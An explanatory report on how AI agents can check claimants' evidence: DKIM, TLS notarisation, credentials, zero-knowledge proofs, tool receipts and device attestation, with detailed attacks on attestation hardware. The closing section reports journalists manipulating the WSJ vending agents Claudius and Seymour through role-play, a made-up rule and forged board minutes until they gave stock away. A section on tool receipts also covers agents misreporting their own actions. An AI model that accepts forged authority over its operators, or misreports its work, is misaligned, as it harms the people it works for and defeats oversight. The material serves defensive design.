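Customers also send emails as evidence, such as one in which a shop's employee approves a refund. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM. The server hashes the body and some of the headers, including From and Subject, then signs the hash and puts the signature in a new header. That header also names the signing domain, such as the shop's web address. Anyone who receives the message can look up the domain's public key in the internet's domain name system and check the signature.

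Under *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), a domain that signs an email takes "some responsibility" for it. A valid signature shows only that the hashed content has not changed since the domain signed it. The standard doesn't require the signing domain to match the address in the From line, so an agent that checks only whether the signature is valid could accept a message that displays a shop's address but carries another domain's signature. The hash may also cover only part of the message, in which case the agent should disregard the rest.

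A signature from the shop's own domain is good evidence that the shop's mail system sent those words. A signature from a public mail provider shows much less, because the provider signs whatever its users write. An automatic reply from the shop may quote a customer's complaint, and the shop's signature then covers the customer's words too, so the agent has to check who wrote each part.

Ordinary forwarding loses the signature because it copies only the visible text into a new message and leaves out the original headers, where the signature is stored. Screenshots and retyped text lose it too. The agent needs the original message file, which the claimant can send as an attachment. Users can download this file from Gmail and Yahoo, according to Forensic Focus' *Leveraging DKIM In Email Forensics*.

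A journalist at the news organisation ProPublica followed this procedure with emails from Marc Kasowitz, a lawyer for Donald Trump, that a source had forwarded. According to ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC*, the lawyer's firm did not sign its mail, but Google had added a signature under a related standard, ARC, when the message reached the source's Gmail account. The signature showed that the journalist's copy matched the one the source had received, but it could not show whether the person named on the account had typed the message or whether someone had hacked the sender's server.

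A valid signature is stronger evidence that an email is authentic than a failed check is that it was forged. ProPublica reports that some mail servers add or remove a space at the end of a message, which breaks the signature. Domains also replace their keys, so an old email may fail because the public key is no longer available. Crocker and colleagues state that archiving messages was never a goal of the design. An agent should check an email when it arrives and store the result, instead of waiting for a dispute.

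### Proving that a website sent the data

A customer can see a bank balance or an order history on a website but has no signed copy to give to anyone else. Under TLS, the protocol that secures the connection, the bank proves its identity with a certificate and then agrees on shared secret keys with the browser. Each later message carries a short authentication code made with one of these keys.

When a bank sends a customer's balance over TLS, it attaches a code made with a key that the customer also holds. The customer can use the code to check that the balance came from the bank, but could also make a valid code for any other balance. A recording of a genuine TLS session is therefore no better evidence to an outsider than a typed statement.

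Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, solved this by keeping part of the key from the customer until it is too late to cheat. Their protocol has three roles. The *prover* is the claimant, the *server* belongs to the bank, and the *verifier* is the agent or someone acting for it. It works like this:

1. The prover and the verifier jointly act as a single browser and connect to the bank. Each ends up with a share of the authentication key. The bank holds the whole key and sees an ordinary connection.
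2. The prover logs in and requests the balance. The two parties calculate the request's authentication code together, without the verifier learning the password.
3. When the encrypted reply arrives, the prover sends a copy to the verifier. At this point the prover still lacks half of the key and can't make a valid code for a false reply.
4. The verifier hands over its share. The prover can no longer change the reply, but can choose which lines of it to reveal.

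The key can be split because of how TLS sets it up. The bank picks a secret number *s* and sends *s*·G, where G is a public point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a number is easy, but working back to the number is infeasible. The prover picks *p*, the verifier picks *v*, and the prover sends the bank the sum *p*·G + *v*·G. The bank multiplies this by *s*:

**s·(p·G + v·G) = p·(s·G) + v·(s·G)**

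The prover can calculate *p*·(*s*·G) and the verifier can calculate *v*·(*s*·G), but neither knows the sum, which is the secret that all the keys come from. They then jointly calculate their shares of the keys without revealing their parts of the secret to each other.

TLSNotary, an open-source project of the Ethereum Foundation, follows the same principle. It has added a faster proxy mode, in which the verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the prover and the bank and keeps a copy. The prover then proves that the traffic belongs to a genuine session, without revealing the keys. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compares the two modes for a short request and a two-kilobyte reply. The original mode took between 3.6 seconds on a fibre connection and 15.5 seconds in a browser on cable, while proxy mode took one to two seconds. The original mode is slow mainly because the prover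 has to upload about 30 megabytes before the session can start, which takes about 52 seconds at 5 megabits per second.

### Whom the agent has to trust

In TLSNotary's original mode, the shop or lender runs the verifier itself and needs to trust only the cryptography and the bank. It can also have a third party, called a *notary*, run the verifier and sign the result, which the claimant can then show to anyone. TLSNotary's *Introduction* says that a signed result is worthless to someone who doesn't trust the notary. A notary colluding with the claimant could sign a session that never took place. An agent can require signatures from several notaries, so that a claimant would have to corrupt all of them.

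Proxy mode also assumes that no attacker controls the network between the verifier and the bank. According to TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026), such an attacker could redirect the connection to a false server. A casual user could not do this, but TLSNotary recommends the original mode where the stakes are high. Proxy mode can also fail because the bank sees a connection from the verifier, and many websites block visitors from data centres.

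Even when the notary is honest and the bank is genuine, a claimant can still quote the bank's website misleadingly. Zhang, Maram and colleagues give the example of Bob, who has less than $1,000 in the bank. Bob sends customer service a message containing the text "balance": $5000, opens the page that displays his sent messages, and reveals only those characters, which the bank's server really did send. To prevent this, the claimant must also show where the text sits in the page's structure, so someone has to define in advance what a real balance looks like on each bank's site.

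Websites store a lot of information that their users typed in. A notarised profile page with a birth date shows that the site has that date on record, but the site may never have checked it. The account could also belong to a friend of the claimant, so an agent checking a balance should ask the claimant to reveal the account holder's name too.

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford also applied the technique to agents' own work. They used TLSNotary to show that an agent's answers came from the AI model it was supposed to use and that the person running the agent had not replaced those answers. Notarised calls typically took less than three times as long as direct ones. That suggests a claimant's agent could supply notarised records without annoying delays, though a public notary in their tests accepted only 4 kilobytes of upload and 16 kilobytes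 of download per session.

TLSNotary isn't yet ready for routine use by a shop. It supports TLS 1.2 but not the newer TLS 1.3, so it can't work with a site that accepts only TLS 1.3. The project archived its older versions because of a security vulnerability. Its developers, PSE, planned a production-ready release for the second half of 2026 and had paused work on TLS 1.3. TLSNotary also raises a legal question, because users can export data without the website's approval. Zhang, Maram and colleagues concluded in 2019 that breaking a site's terms of service was not in itself a crime under American case law but could lead to civil penalties.

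### Credentials signed by the issuer

None of this machinery would be necessary if the bank signed the record itself. A *verifiable credential* is a signed digital statement of this kind, in a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium. The bank, employer or university that signs it is the *issuer*, the person who keeps it is the *holder*, and the agent that checks it is the verifier. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, who use such credentials to identify AI agents, describe the sequence:

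1. The holder asks for a credential and signs the request with a secret key.
2. The issuer checks the facts and signs the statement.
3. When the verifier asks for proof, it sends a nonce. The holder signs the nonce together with the credential.
4. The verifier checks the issuer's signature and the holder's.

The nonce stops a thief who has copied the credential without the holder's key, but the holder can still lend the key to someone else.

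A camera maker's key shows which device produced a photograph, but the maker knows nothing about the broken mug in it. An employer that signs a salary statement does know the salary, though the agent still has to trust the employer, as Xu and colleagues do when they assume that issuers behave correctly. A claimant could set up a company and sign a false salary statement with its key, so the agent needs a list of issuers it accepts for each kind of fact.

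A credential also shows only what was true when it was issued. An employee who resigned yesterday may still hold a valid credential from last month. Xu and colleagues treat this as a serious limitation for AI agents, because an agent's workload and abilities can change within minutes. They therefore add a live test before each interaction. For a loan application, a short expiry date and a check for revocation may be enough.

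The greater difficulty is that the issuer has to take part. Zhang, Maram and colleagues designed DECO to avoid this problem, because a website that signs data can also decide what its customers may export. Email receipts are a partial exception, since a shop that signs its mail with DKIM has already issued a signed record of the purchase, whether or not it meant to.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A lender may need to know only that an applicant earns more than $50,000, but a payslip also discloses the exact salary, the employer and often a home address. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, a dishonest prover has a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement, and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

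Gopalakrishna built a system in which AI agents exchange such proofs. In the main example, a trading agent shows a risk agent that a customer's order doesn't exceed $10 million, without disclosing that the order is for $7.35 million. The trading agent starts by making a *commitment* to the amount, which works like a sealed envelope:

**C = v·G + r·H**

Here *v* is the amount in cents, *r* is a random number, and G and H are public points on an elliptic curve. The random number hides the amount, and the agent can't later open the commitment to a different amount. The risk agent can subtract C from (cap)·G to get a commitment to the cap minus *v* without knowing *v* or *r*.

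The trading agent then proves that both hidden numbers lie between 0 and 2³² − 1, or about 4.29 billion. With a cap of 1,000,000,000 cents, the numbers are 735,000,000 and 265,000,000, so the proof succeeds. If the order were for $12.5 million, the difference would be negative. The arithmetic has no negative numbers, so the difference would wrap around to a positive number far above the range, and no valid proof would exist.

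Such a proof is 608 bytes. On a single virtual processor core, making one took 6.2 milliseconds and checking it took 1.02. The calculation also includes a nonce, the order's reference number and the identities of both agents, so a proof for one order fails if someone presents it with another. All eleven of Gopalakrishna's simulated attacks failed, including 2,000 random attempts at forgery. Gopalakrishna acknowledges that those attempts only check the programming. The security depends on established mathematics.

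The system also requires a separate team to sign each rule that agents must obey. If agents could write their own rules, a compromised one might set the cap at $20 million and then truthfully prove that it had complied.

### The source-integrity gap

A much simpler option for a compromised agent with a $12.5 million order is to put $7.35 million in the commitment and make a valid proof about that number. The proof includes the order's reference number but doesn't connect the committed amount to the amount in the order system. Gopalakrishna calls this the *source-integrity gap* and considers it the main limit on this approach, more than the resources needed to make proofs.

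The same would happen with a loan applicant who typed in a false salary. Applicants could prove that the salary they entered exceeds $50,000 whether it was real or invented. A valid proof would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and an agent that recorded the salary as "cryptographically verified" would create false assurance.

To close the gap, somebody has to connect the hidden number to its source. Gopalakrishna prefers to have the order system or the employer make and sign the commitment, so that the agent presenting the proof never handles the number. Alternatively, the source can give the agent the number and a signature that covers the commitment. The paper also describes a version that relies on hardware attestation, but Gopalakrishna tested it only with a mock attestation authority whose secret anyone could work out. That test shows that the software's steps fit together, but it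 doesn't measure security against a real attacker.

DECO instead closes the gap by proving statements about data that the verifier has already tied to a TLS session. Bob could prove that the balance on the bank's page exceeds $1,000 without revealing it. This is much slower. A proof of age from a university website took 3.67 seconds to make, and a proof about a stock price took 12.97 seconds. These figures come from older software on different hardware, so they are only loosely comparable with 6.2 milliseconds. But part of the difference comes from showing that the number came from an encrypted web page, which Gopalakrishna's faster proof doesn't do.

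Lawmakers are beginning to favour zero-knowledge proofs. Gopalakrishna notes that the EU's 2024 regulation on digital identity wallets names them as a way to confirm a statement about someone without disclosing the data behind it. If governments issue the signed data in those wallets, a proof that the holder is over 18 would rest on a government record, so the gap between what the proof shows and what is true would be small.

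### Signed receipts for an agent's own actions

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, argues that simpler signed records are usually a better choice than zero-knowledge proofs. Basu and Gopalakrishna address different problems, so they don't disagree as directly as the title suggests. Basu wants to catch an agent that misreports its own work, such as one that tells its user it searched for an email and found nothing when it never ran the search. The paper does not cover evidence that a claimant gives an agent.

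In Basu's system, when the language model calls a search tool, separate software runs the search. That software writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and hashes of the input and output, and signs it with a key the model can't access. It then compares the model's answer with the receipts. In a test with 1,800 artificial cases, the system caught 91% of the false reports and wrongly flagged 4% of the accurate answers, adding about 12 milliseconds. The test had equal numbers of six types of false report, but the detection rates for the six types average about 87%, so the 91% figure may be slightly high.

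Basu objects that zero-knowledge proofs take minutes. This is true of the proofs Basu discusses, which show that a large language model carried out its calculations correctly, but the objection doesn't apply to Gopalakrishna's proofs about a single number. Basu also rightly notes that a model can carry out its calculations correctly and still give a false answer, a problem closely related to the source-integrity gap.

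Receipts have the same gap. A receipt is valid even if the search tool returned wrong data. Signing and checking a receipt also use the same secret key, so receipts can't convince an outsider who suspects the key's owner. They can still help a refund agent's operator. When the agent reports that it looked up a parcel with the carrier, the operator can confirm that the lookup took place and see what the carrier returned.

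### Asking the source directly

In a source check, the agent gets the record directly from the carrier, bank or employer instead of relying on the claimant's copy. To beat it, a forger would have to break into the source's systems, corrupt an employee, or get false information into the record beforehand, all of which are much harder than editing a PDF. The agent must find the source's contact details independently, because a forged payslip could list an accomplice's telephone number.

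Several of the methods described above can tell a lender about an applicant's bank balance, but they ask different things of the bank.

| Method | What the bank has to do | What the lender learns | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notarised web session | Nothing | The lines the applicant reveals | 1 to 16 seconds on the connections TLSNotary tested |
| Credential signed by the bank | Issue it | The balance on the date of issue | Almost none once issued |
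| Zero-knowledge proof about a number the bank has signed | Sign a commitment | Whether the balance exceeds the limit | Milliseconds once signed |
| Direct query to the bank | Give the lender access | Whatever the access covers, as of now | Under a second if automated, possibly days if not |

Access is often the main obstacle to querying a source directly. A shop that ships parcels normally has an account with the carrier and can look up its own deliveries, but it has no such arrangement with a customer's bank. Some online services let customers authorise another company to fetch particular records, but the service decides which records to offer. Checks against public web pages can fail too. Basu's system fetches pages again to check an agent's citations, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. Some of these requests fail because a site limits automated visits, blocks certain countries or has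 changed the page.

A lender also needs the applicant's permission to ask the bank, and that permission should cover no more than the decision requires. EU data protection law limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, so a lender that needs one yes-or-no answer would find it hard to justify collecting a year of transactions. A direct query may be more intrusive than a notarised session or a zero-knowledge proof, both of which let the applicant control what the lender sees.

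The source can also be wrong. As an illustration, suppose a buyer reports that a parcel never arrived, the odds that such a claim is true are 19 to 1, and the carrier's record shows no delivery for 70% of true claims and 2% of false ones. A record of no delivery has a likelihood ratio of 35 (0.70 ÷ 0.02) and raises the odds to 665 to 1. A record of delivery has a ratio of about 0.31 (0.30 ÷ 0.98) and lowers the odds only to about 6 to 1. It is weak evidence against the buyer because thieves take parcels from doorsteps and drivers leave them at the wrong house. An agent that treated the carrier's record as final would turn away many honest buyers.

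Some facts have no independent source. The carrier can confirm that the mug arrived on Tuesday, but probably has no record of a crack in the handle. In other disputes, the only source is the party that would have to pay. The hosting firm's agent can compare the customer's pasted log with the firm's own almost instantly, without needing consent. But the customer has no reason to trust the firm's log either, since the firm could edit it just as easily. If the two companies exchanged hashes of their logs every hour, neither could change its record of the outage undetected once the dispute had begun.

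## Remote attestation of devices and software

The hosting firm could make its outage log more credible to its customer by showing that an unmodified monitoring program wrote it. The customer can't inspect the firm's server, but the server's processor can sign a statement about the software it is running. Many phones can produce such statements too, so an insurer can check that a photograph came from its own app rather than a folder of downloaded pictures.

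The usual names for the parties come from *RFC 9334*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body. The *Attester* is the device that produces information about itself, called *Evidence*. The *Verifier* checks the Evidence against a policy and produces *Attestation Results*, which the *Relying Party* uses to decide whether to trust the Attester. An AI agent is normally the Relying Party. A separate program does the cryptography and gives the agent a short result, such as "genuine phone, current version of the app".

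### From the nonce to the result

The details vary between manufacturers, but the sequence is much the same:

1. The Verifier sends the device a nonce, so that an old reply won't pass.
2. The device measures its software, which means that it hashes each component as the component loads. Many devices combine the hashes in order, as a hash-chained log does, so a change to any component changes the final value.
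3. The hardware signs the measurement, the nonce and a hash of any data that the software wants to attach. It uses a secret key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The Verifier checks the signature, traces the certificate back to the manufacturer and looks for revocations. It then compares the nonce with the one it sent and the measurement with the values it expects.

The signature in the third step is

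**σ = Sign(k, m ‖ n ‖ H(d))**

where *k* is the secret key, *m* the measurement, *n* the nonce and *d* the attached data. The device sends *m*, *n*, H(*d*) and σ together with its certificate.

A Verifier that doesn't compare *m* with a list of acceptable measurements can confirm only that some genuine device is running some program. Someone has to add to that list with every software update. A match identifies the program but not what it does. For example, Google publishes the firmware that starts its protected cloud machines, but not the source code. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, a customer can confirm which firmware is running but would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does.

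### A photograph from an insurer's app

Suppose a driver reports a dented car door, and the insurer accepts photographs only through its own Android app. The insurer's server sends the app a nonce. The app then has the phone's secure hardware create a new key pair and return a certificate for it, which contains the nonce, the state in which the phone started up and the identity of the app that may use the key. The driver uses the app to photograph the door, and the app signs the photograph's hash with the new private key. In the formula, *d* is the new public key, and a second signature links the photograph to it.

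Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to verify every signature in the certificate chain and check that no key is on the revocation list and that the chain ends in Google's root key. They should also check the stated security level, because some phones create such keys in ordinary software. The two hardware levels are TrustedEnvironment, for a trusted execution environment (an isolated part of the processor), and StrongBox, for a separate security chip.

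If everything passes, the insurer has good evidence that its unmodified app, on a genuine phone, signed this photograph after the server sent the nonce. It still doesn't know:

- what stood in front of the lens, which could have been a generated dent on a monitor or a real dent in a neighbour's car
- how or when the dent happened, since the nonce dates the signature and not the damage
- who held the phone, or whether that person owns the car
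- whether the pixels came from the camera's sensor, because the connection between sensor and processor is usually unprotected
- whether someone took control of the phone after it started, since a flaw in a genuine operating system can let an attacker change what the app does without changing the measurement
- whether the app itself has a flaw.

Nikon's camera was running Nikon's own software when it signed a picture it had not taken, so attestation would not have detected the problem.

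The check still makes cheating harder for the driver, who could otherwise upload any picture from the web or edit the dent with AI. A casual user now has to photograph a screen or find a dented car, and an organised fraudster has to do that repeatedly or obtain a key.

### Phone attestation and server attestation

Different systems attest to different things, so "the device passed attestation" can mean several things.

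| System | What the attestation identifies | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Android Key Attestation | A key in the phone's hardware, the phone's start-up state and the app that may use the key | The phone's hardware, usually under Google's root key |
| Google Play Integrity | Whether the app and the phone match what Google expects | Google's servers |
| Apple App Attest | A hardware key that belongs to a genuine copy of an app | Apple's servers |
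| Intel SGX | One protected part of a program | Intel |
| Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine (a computer simulated inside a larger one) | Intel or AMD |
| Nvidia confidential computing | A graphics processor and its firmware | Nvidia |

An insurer that uses Play Integrity gets Google's verdict and has less to check itself. Key Attestation lets it set its own policy, but it has to keep up with certificates and revocations. Checking a photograph would normally involve one of the three phone systems. The server systems suit claims about computation, such as the hosting firm's claim that a particular program wrote the log, or a company's claim that its agent ran an approved model.

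The two groups also protect against different people. A phone's owner has constant physical access to it and may be lying, so the hardware has to withstand the owner. Server systems mainly protect customers who rent space in a guarded data centre against the operator's *software*. The hardware manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks. Chuang, Seto and colleagues' *TEE.fail* (2026), by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company, points out that many blockchain networks ignored this limit and admitted any computer with a valid attestation, wherever it was and whoever owned it. An agent makes the same mistake if it accepts an attestation from a server in the claimant's own office.

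### Leaked phone keys

Anyone who has a phone's attestation key can sign a false statement that a modified phone is genuine. Guardsquare (2026), which sells protection for mobile apps, describes how such keys circulate in online forums and private groups. A fraudster who obtains a leaked key needs much less skill than the person who extracted it. The people who share keys keep changing the place and the file format to delay discovery, because once a key is found in public, its serial number may be added to a revocation list.

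Revoking a leaked key also affects honest people, because many phones share it. Android's designers chose shared keys for privacy, since a key unique to each phone would let every app that requests an attestation recognise the phone. Android's compatibility rules, in a copy published by Unplugged, say that manufacturers can comply by using one key for a whole model if they produce fewer than 100,000 units. If they produce more, they may use a different key for each 100,000. If such a key leaks, Google can leave it valid and let forgeries pass, or revoke it and make perhaps 100,000 genuine phones fail. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes the same problem for entire manufacturing batches.

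Google's published list shows whether a key has been revoked permanently or suspended temporarily, and can give a reason, such as a stolen key or a software flaw (Google, 2019). An insurer could use the list to explain to a customer why a phone failed attestation, instead of recording the failure as suspected fraud.

A newer method, Remote Key Provisioning, reduces the damage from a leak. A phone obtains its attestation certificates from Google's servers after it leaves the factory, so they can be replaced without replacing the phone. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* explains that the change was meant to keep owners from losing access to services after a leak. Phones designed for older versions of Android may still depend on a factory key.

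### Relaying the request to another device

A forger can sometimes defeat attestation without stealing a key. If the insurer's server asks for an attestation and then accepts a photograph through a separate upload, a fraudster can forward the nonce to a clean phone, return that phone's valid reply, and upload a generated picture from a laptop. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the clean phone signs each new nonce correctly. The computer scientist Bryan Parno described this problem in 2008 and named it the cuckoo attack.

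In the insurer's case, the remedy is to have the attested key sign the photograph. The clean phone's attestation then covers only pictures that the insurer's app took on that phone, so the fraudster would again have to photograph a monitor. The fraudster could still use one clean phone to support claims from hundreds of accounts, but the insurer might notice this if the app registers a lasting key with each account.

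Relaying is harder to prevent when one attestation covers several parts of a computer. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from one computer as if it belonged to another. Software that relied on it then passed the check while running without hardware protection. Each signature was valid, but the Verifier could not reliably detect that the graphics processor and the rest of the machine were in different places.

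### Three attacks on server memory

In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three cheap ways for someone with physical access to a server to defeat its attestation. All three use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

A protected processor encrypts data before sending it to memory. Current server chips do this deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text as long as the encryption key stays the same (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026). Someone who watches the traffic can learn what certain known values look like when encrypted, then recognise those values while the processor is using a secret key. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this by varying the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues describe the move to deterministic encryption as a step back that allowed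 Intel to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, which newer servers use |
| Access needed | The server's motherboard | The server's memory, for up to 45 minutes | The server's memory and control of its operating system, for about 15 minutes |
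| Systems affected | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the researchers extracted | Data from protected memory | An SGX attestation key | Intel's certification key for the machine, and signing keys from a program on an AMD machine |

KU Leuven, which developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the attack leaves no trace and that data-centre maintenance staff, for example, could carry it out. Battering RAM exposes data and also redirects memory addresses. The WireTap researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), describe their own attack as mainly a breach of confidentiality and Battering RAM as mainly a breach of integrity.

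WireTap and TEE.fail affect attestation more directly. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment for WireTap can come from readily available second-hand electronics. The researchers extracted a key and used it to forge an attestation, which let them join the test version of a blockchain network and receive one of its central secrets.

TEE.fail went further by breaking Intel machines that were fully up to date. With a machine's certification key, the team could approve its own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. One forged report contained meaningless measurements but still received Intel's highest trust status. A Verifier that compared the measurements with its own list would have rejected that report, but the team could have signed the expected values instead.

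TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes according to the Ritual engineer's review, while *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) refers to a three-minute attack. Either is short enough for a dishonest owner, and the equipment's cost matters more. Earlier work put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. At $1,000, a fraudster who used one extracted key for 10,000 false reports would spend 10 cents per report on equipment. The fraudster would also have to pay for a suitable server and take the time to learn the technique.

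The manufacturers don't plan to fix this on existing chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company will provide no mitigation because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel takes the same position, and told the TEE.fail team that an update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory. This is consistent with what the two companies had promised customers. It also means an agent should give little weight to a valid report from a server in an unknown location.

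### Evidence of who holds the machine

An interposer requires physical access, so a Verifier can ask for evidence that the server is in a guarded building. Ordinary attestation doesn't provide this evidence. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a report from an Intel TDX server rented from a conventional hosting company looks the same as one produced in an attacker's garage. Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds sign a statement that a machine belongs to them. Google's cloud did not do this for its standard protected machines at the time of the review, though Google was reportedly working on it.

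Sakurai, who works at a Japanese confidential-computing company, proposes that any organisation could sign such statements. Each processor has a unique identifier that appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate. The organisation signs the identifiers of its own machines, and the Verifier checks that the identifier in the report is on a certificate from that organisation. A report forged with a key extracted from some other server will carry the wrong identifier. In a prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel TDX. The prototype also supports AMD and Arm processors, though Sakurai had to test the Arm version on an emulator.

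Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements. Earlier in 2026, the Ritual engineer described the scheme's tools as unfinished, but according to Sakurai, Intel was distributing the scheme with its attestation software by September. Several blockchain networks have responded more simply, by keeping lists of approved machines. Every affected network that published a response already had some control of this kind or added one afterwards.

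These schemes shift trust from hardware to an organisation. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own servers. If the hosting firm attests to its monitoring program on its own machine, its signed endorsement adds nothing to the dispute, because the customer already doubts the firm and the firm has access to the memory slots. A monitoring program on another company's server would serve the customer better, although a hosting firm is unlikely to tamper with its hardware to avoid crediting 30 minutes of downtime.

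### Software attacks on AMD's attestation

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that someone who controls a server's software can misdirect traffic inside its AMD processor during startup, without opening the server. The attacker can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports.

Manufacturers can often repair software flaws, and attestation is supposed to reveal whether a server has the repair. When Google's researchers found a different flaw in AMD's system, AMD issued an update and made it visible in the attestation report. That visibility depends on older firmware being unable to pass itself off as newer firmware. AMD's designers use a chain of hashes to ensure this. In simplified form,

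**s(v − 1) = H(s(v))**

where s(255) is a secret built into the chip, and firmware version *v* receives only s(*v*). The firmware can calculate the secrets of older versions by hashing, but it can't reverse the hash to get those of newer ones. AMD's certificates cover keys that come from these secrets, so a report signed with the key for version 20 should be impossible to produce on version 19.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted s(255), the secret at the top of the chain, from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. They used a firmware-loading flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, together with a weakness in how the chip protects its built-in secrets. The hardware blocked reading the secret but not overwriting it, which was enough to work out its value. An attacker with s(255) can sign a valid report for any firmware version,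 including versions AMD has not released, so requiring the latest update does not protect a Verifier against this attack.

The attacker needs complete control of a Milan server's software and firmware, but doesn't need to physically alter the hardware. The secret differs from chip to chip, so breaking one server doesn't compromise the others. In May 2026, AMD published a security notice about the first flaw. Shen and Qin have published their attack code, so repeating the attack now takes less skill. For high-value claims, a cautious Verifier could refuse Milan processors unless it recognises the individual machine and trusts its operator.

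### People with older or modified devices

An insurer that requires attestation will turn away some honest people. Some phones lack the necessary hardware, so Google tells developers to confirm support before relying on attestation. Others belong to a batch whose key has leaked. Some owners have replaced the operating system, often for privacy. A blog post by theluckystrike points out that attestation lets apps detect this replacement, and mentions GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, as one reason people unlock their phones.

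Suppose 5% of claims are false, 90% of honest claimants have a phone that passes, and 20% of dishonest ones get a false photograph through. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 (0.90 ÷ 0.20) and raises the odds that a claim is true from 19 to 1 to about 86 to 1. A failure has a ratio of 0.125 (0.10 ÷ 0.80) and lowers the odds to about 2.4 to 1, so about seven of every ten claimants who fail are honest. These honest claimants are probably poorer than those who pass, since people with less money tend to keep their phones longer.

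Google responds to part of this objection by saying that its hardware features are open to any developer. In a report on digital identity documents, it argues that an open interface keeps users from being locked into one brand of phone or one company's wallet app. That is a fair answer to the worry about brands, but an open interface doesn't help someone whose phone lacks the hardware, or whose bank accepts only the operating systems that Google approves.

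The insurer has a legitimate concern about some modified phones. If a phone's start-up checks are off, its owner can change what the camera passes to the app. But GrapheneOS can run with those checks on, and Android's attestation record then identifies the key that verified the system. The insurer could accept that key as well as the manufacturers' keys. Few companies are likely to do this for a small group of customers unless somebody presses them.

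The insurer can offer another route, such as an inspection at a repair shop. If that route is easier to cheat than the app, dishonest claimants will say that their phones are too old. An inspection is a good alternative because the inspector sees the actual car, which attestation can't show. Inspecting a cracked mug would cost more than the refund, so a retailer would do better to treat attestation as optional evidence in the claimant's favour.

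### Secret keys and sound algorithms

Most of the failures above involved a stolen key or hardware that signed something for the wrong person. In none of them did anyone break the mathematics of signatures, which attestations, signed photographs, emails and bank credentials all depend on. If someone did break it, certificates and revocation lists would not protect anyone, because they rely on signatures too.

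The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 make this possibility less remote. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but they haven't said whether any of the affected algorithms are used for signatures. If the weaknesses affect only encryption, an attacker might be able to read private messages but not forge a signed photograph. Outsiders who haven't seen the details can't tell whether, for example, the elliptic-curve signatures on AMD's attestation reports are at risk.

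The two companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, by the first half of 2027. They had planned to take several years. An insurer can make the same change to its servers and app, but not to the attestation key inside a customer's phone. Only the phone's manufacturer and the company that certifies the key can replace the key's algorithm, and they may never do so for a phone that no longer receives updates.

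## How AI agents judge the evidence they are given

Signatures, attestations and source checks protect an agent only if it uses them. An agent can instead find a forged document plausible and act on it. In late 2025, two agents accepted and acted on forged company papers, including official-looking board minutes. A journalist watching the exchange thought the minutes were obviously AI-generated.

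### The vending machine at the Wall Street Journal

In mid-November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let an AI agent run a snack machine in its newsroom for three weeks. Anthropic supplied the agent, Claudius, which was a customised version of its Claude model. Andon Labs, a startup that builds and tests AI-run businesses, handled the hardware and software. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, and it ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the workplace chat app Slack. The machine was a cabinet and a fridge without sensors or locks, so Claudius's only information was what people told it.

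According to Joanna Stern's account for the newspaper, which To Vima republished, the first version stuck to its rules while only a few colleagues were in the chat. Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, persuaded Claudius over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all. Another journalist, Rob Barry, made up a company rule, told Claudius it was breaking that rule, and said it had to stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

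Anthropic's second version used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added a supervising agent called Seymour Cash to act as chief executive. For a while, Claudius went back to refusing price cuts and special orders. Long then showed it a PDF supposedly proving that the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun and joy for the newspaper's staff. Long also produced minutes of an invented board meeting, which listed people in the chat as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the news to Seymour, who accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

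The agents could have avoided this without detecting the forgery, by asking Andon Labs, which had set up the business and could have told them whether it had a board. Asking the supposed directors would have been useless, since they were customers who stood to get free snacks. But the only consultation Stern describes is between Seymour and Claudius, which had brought the papers.

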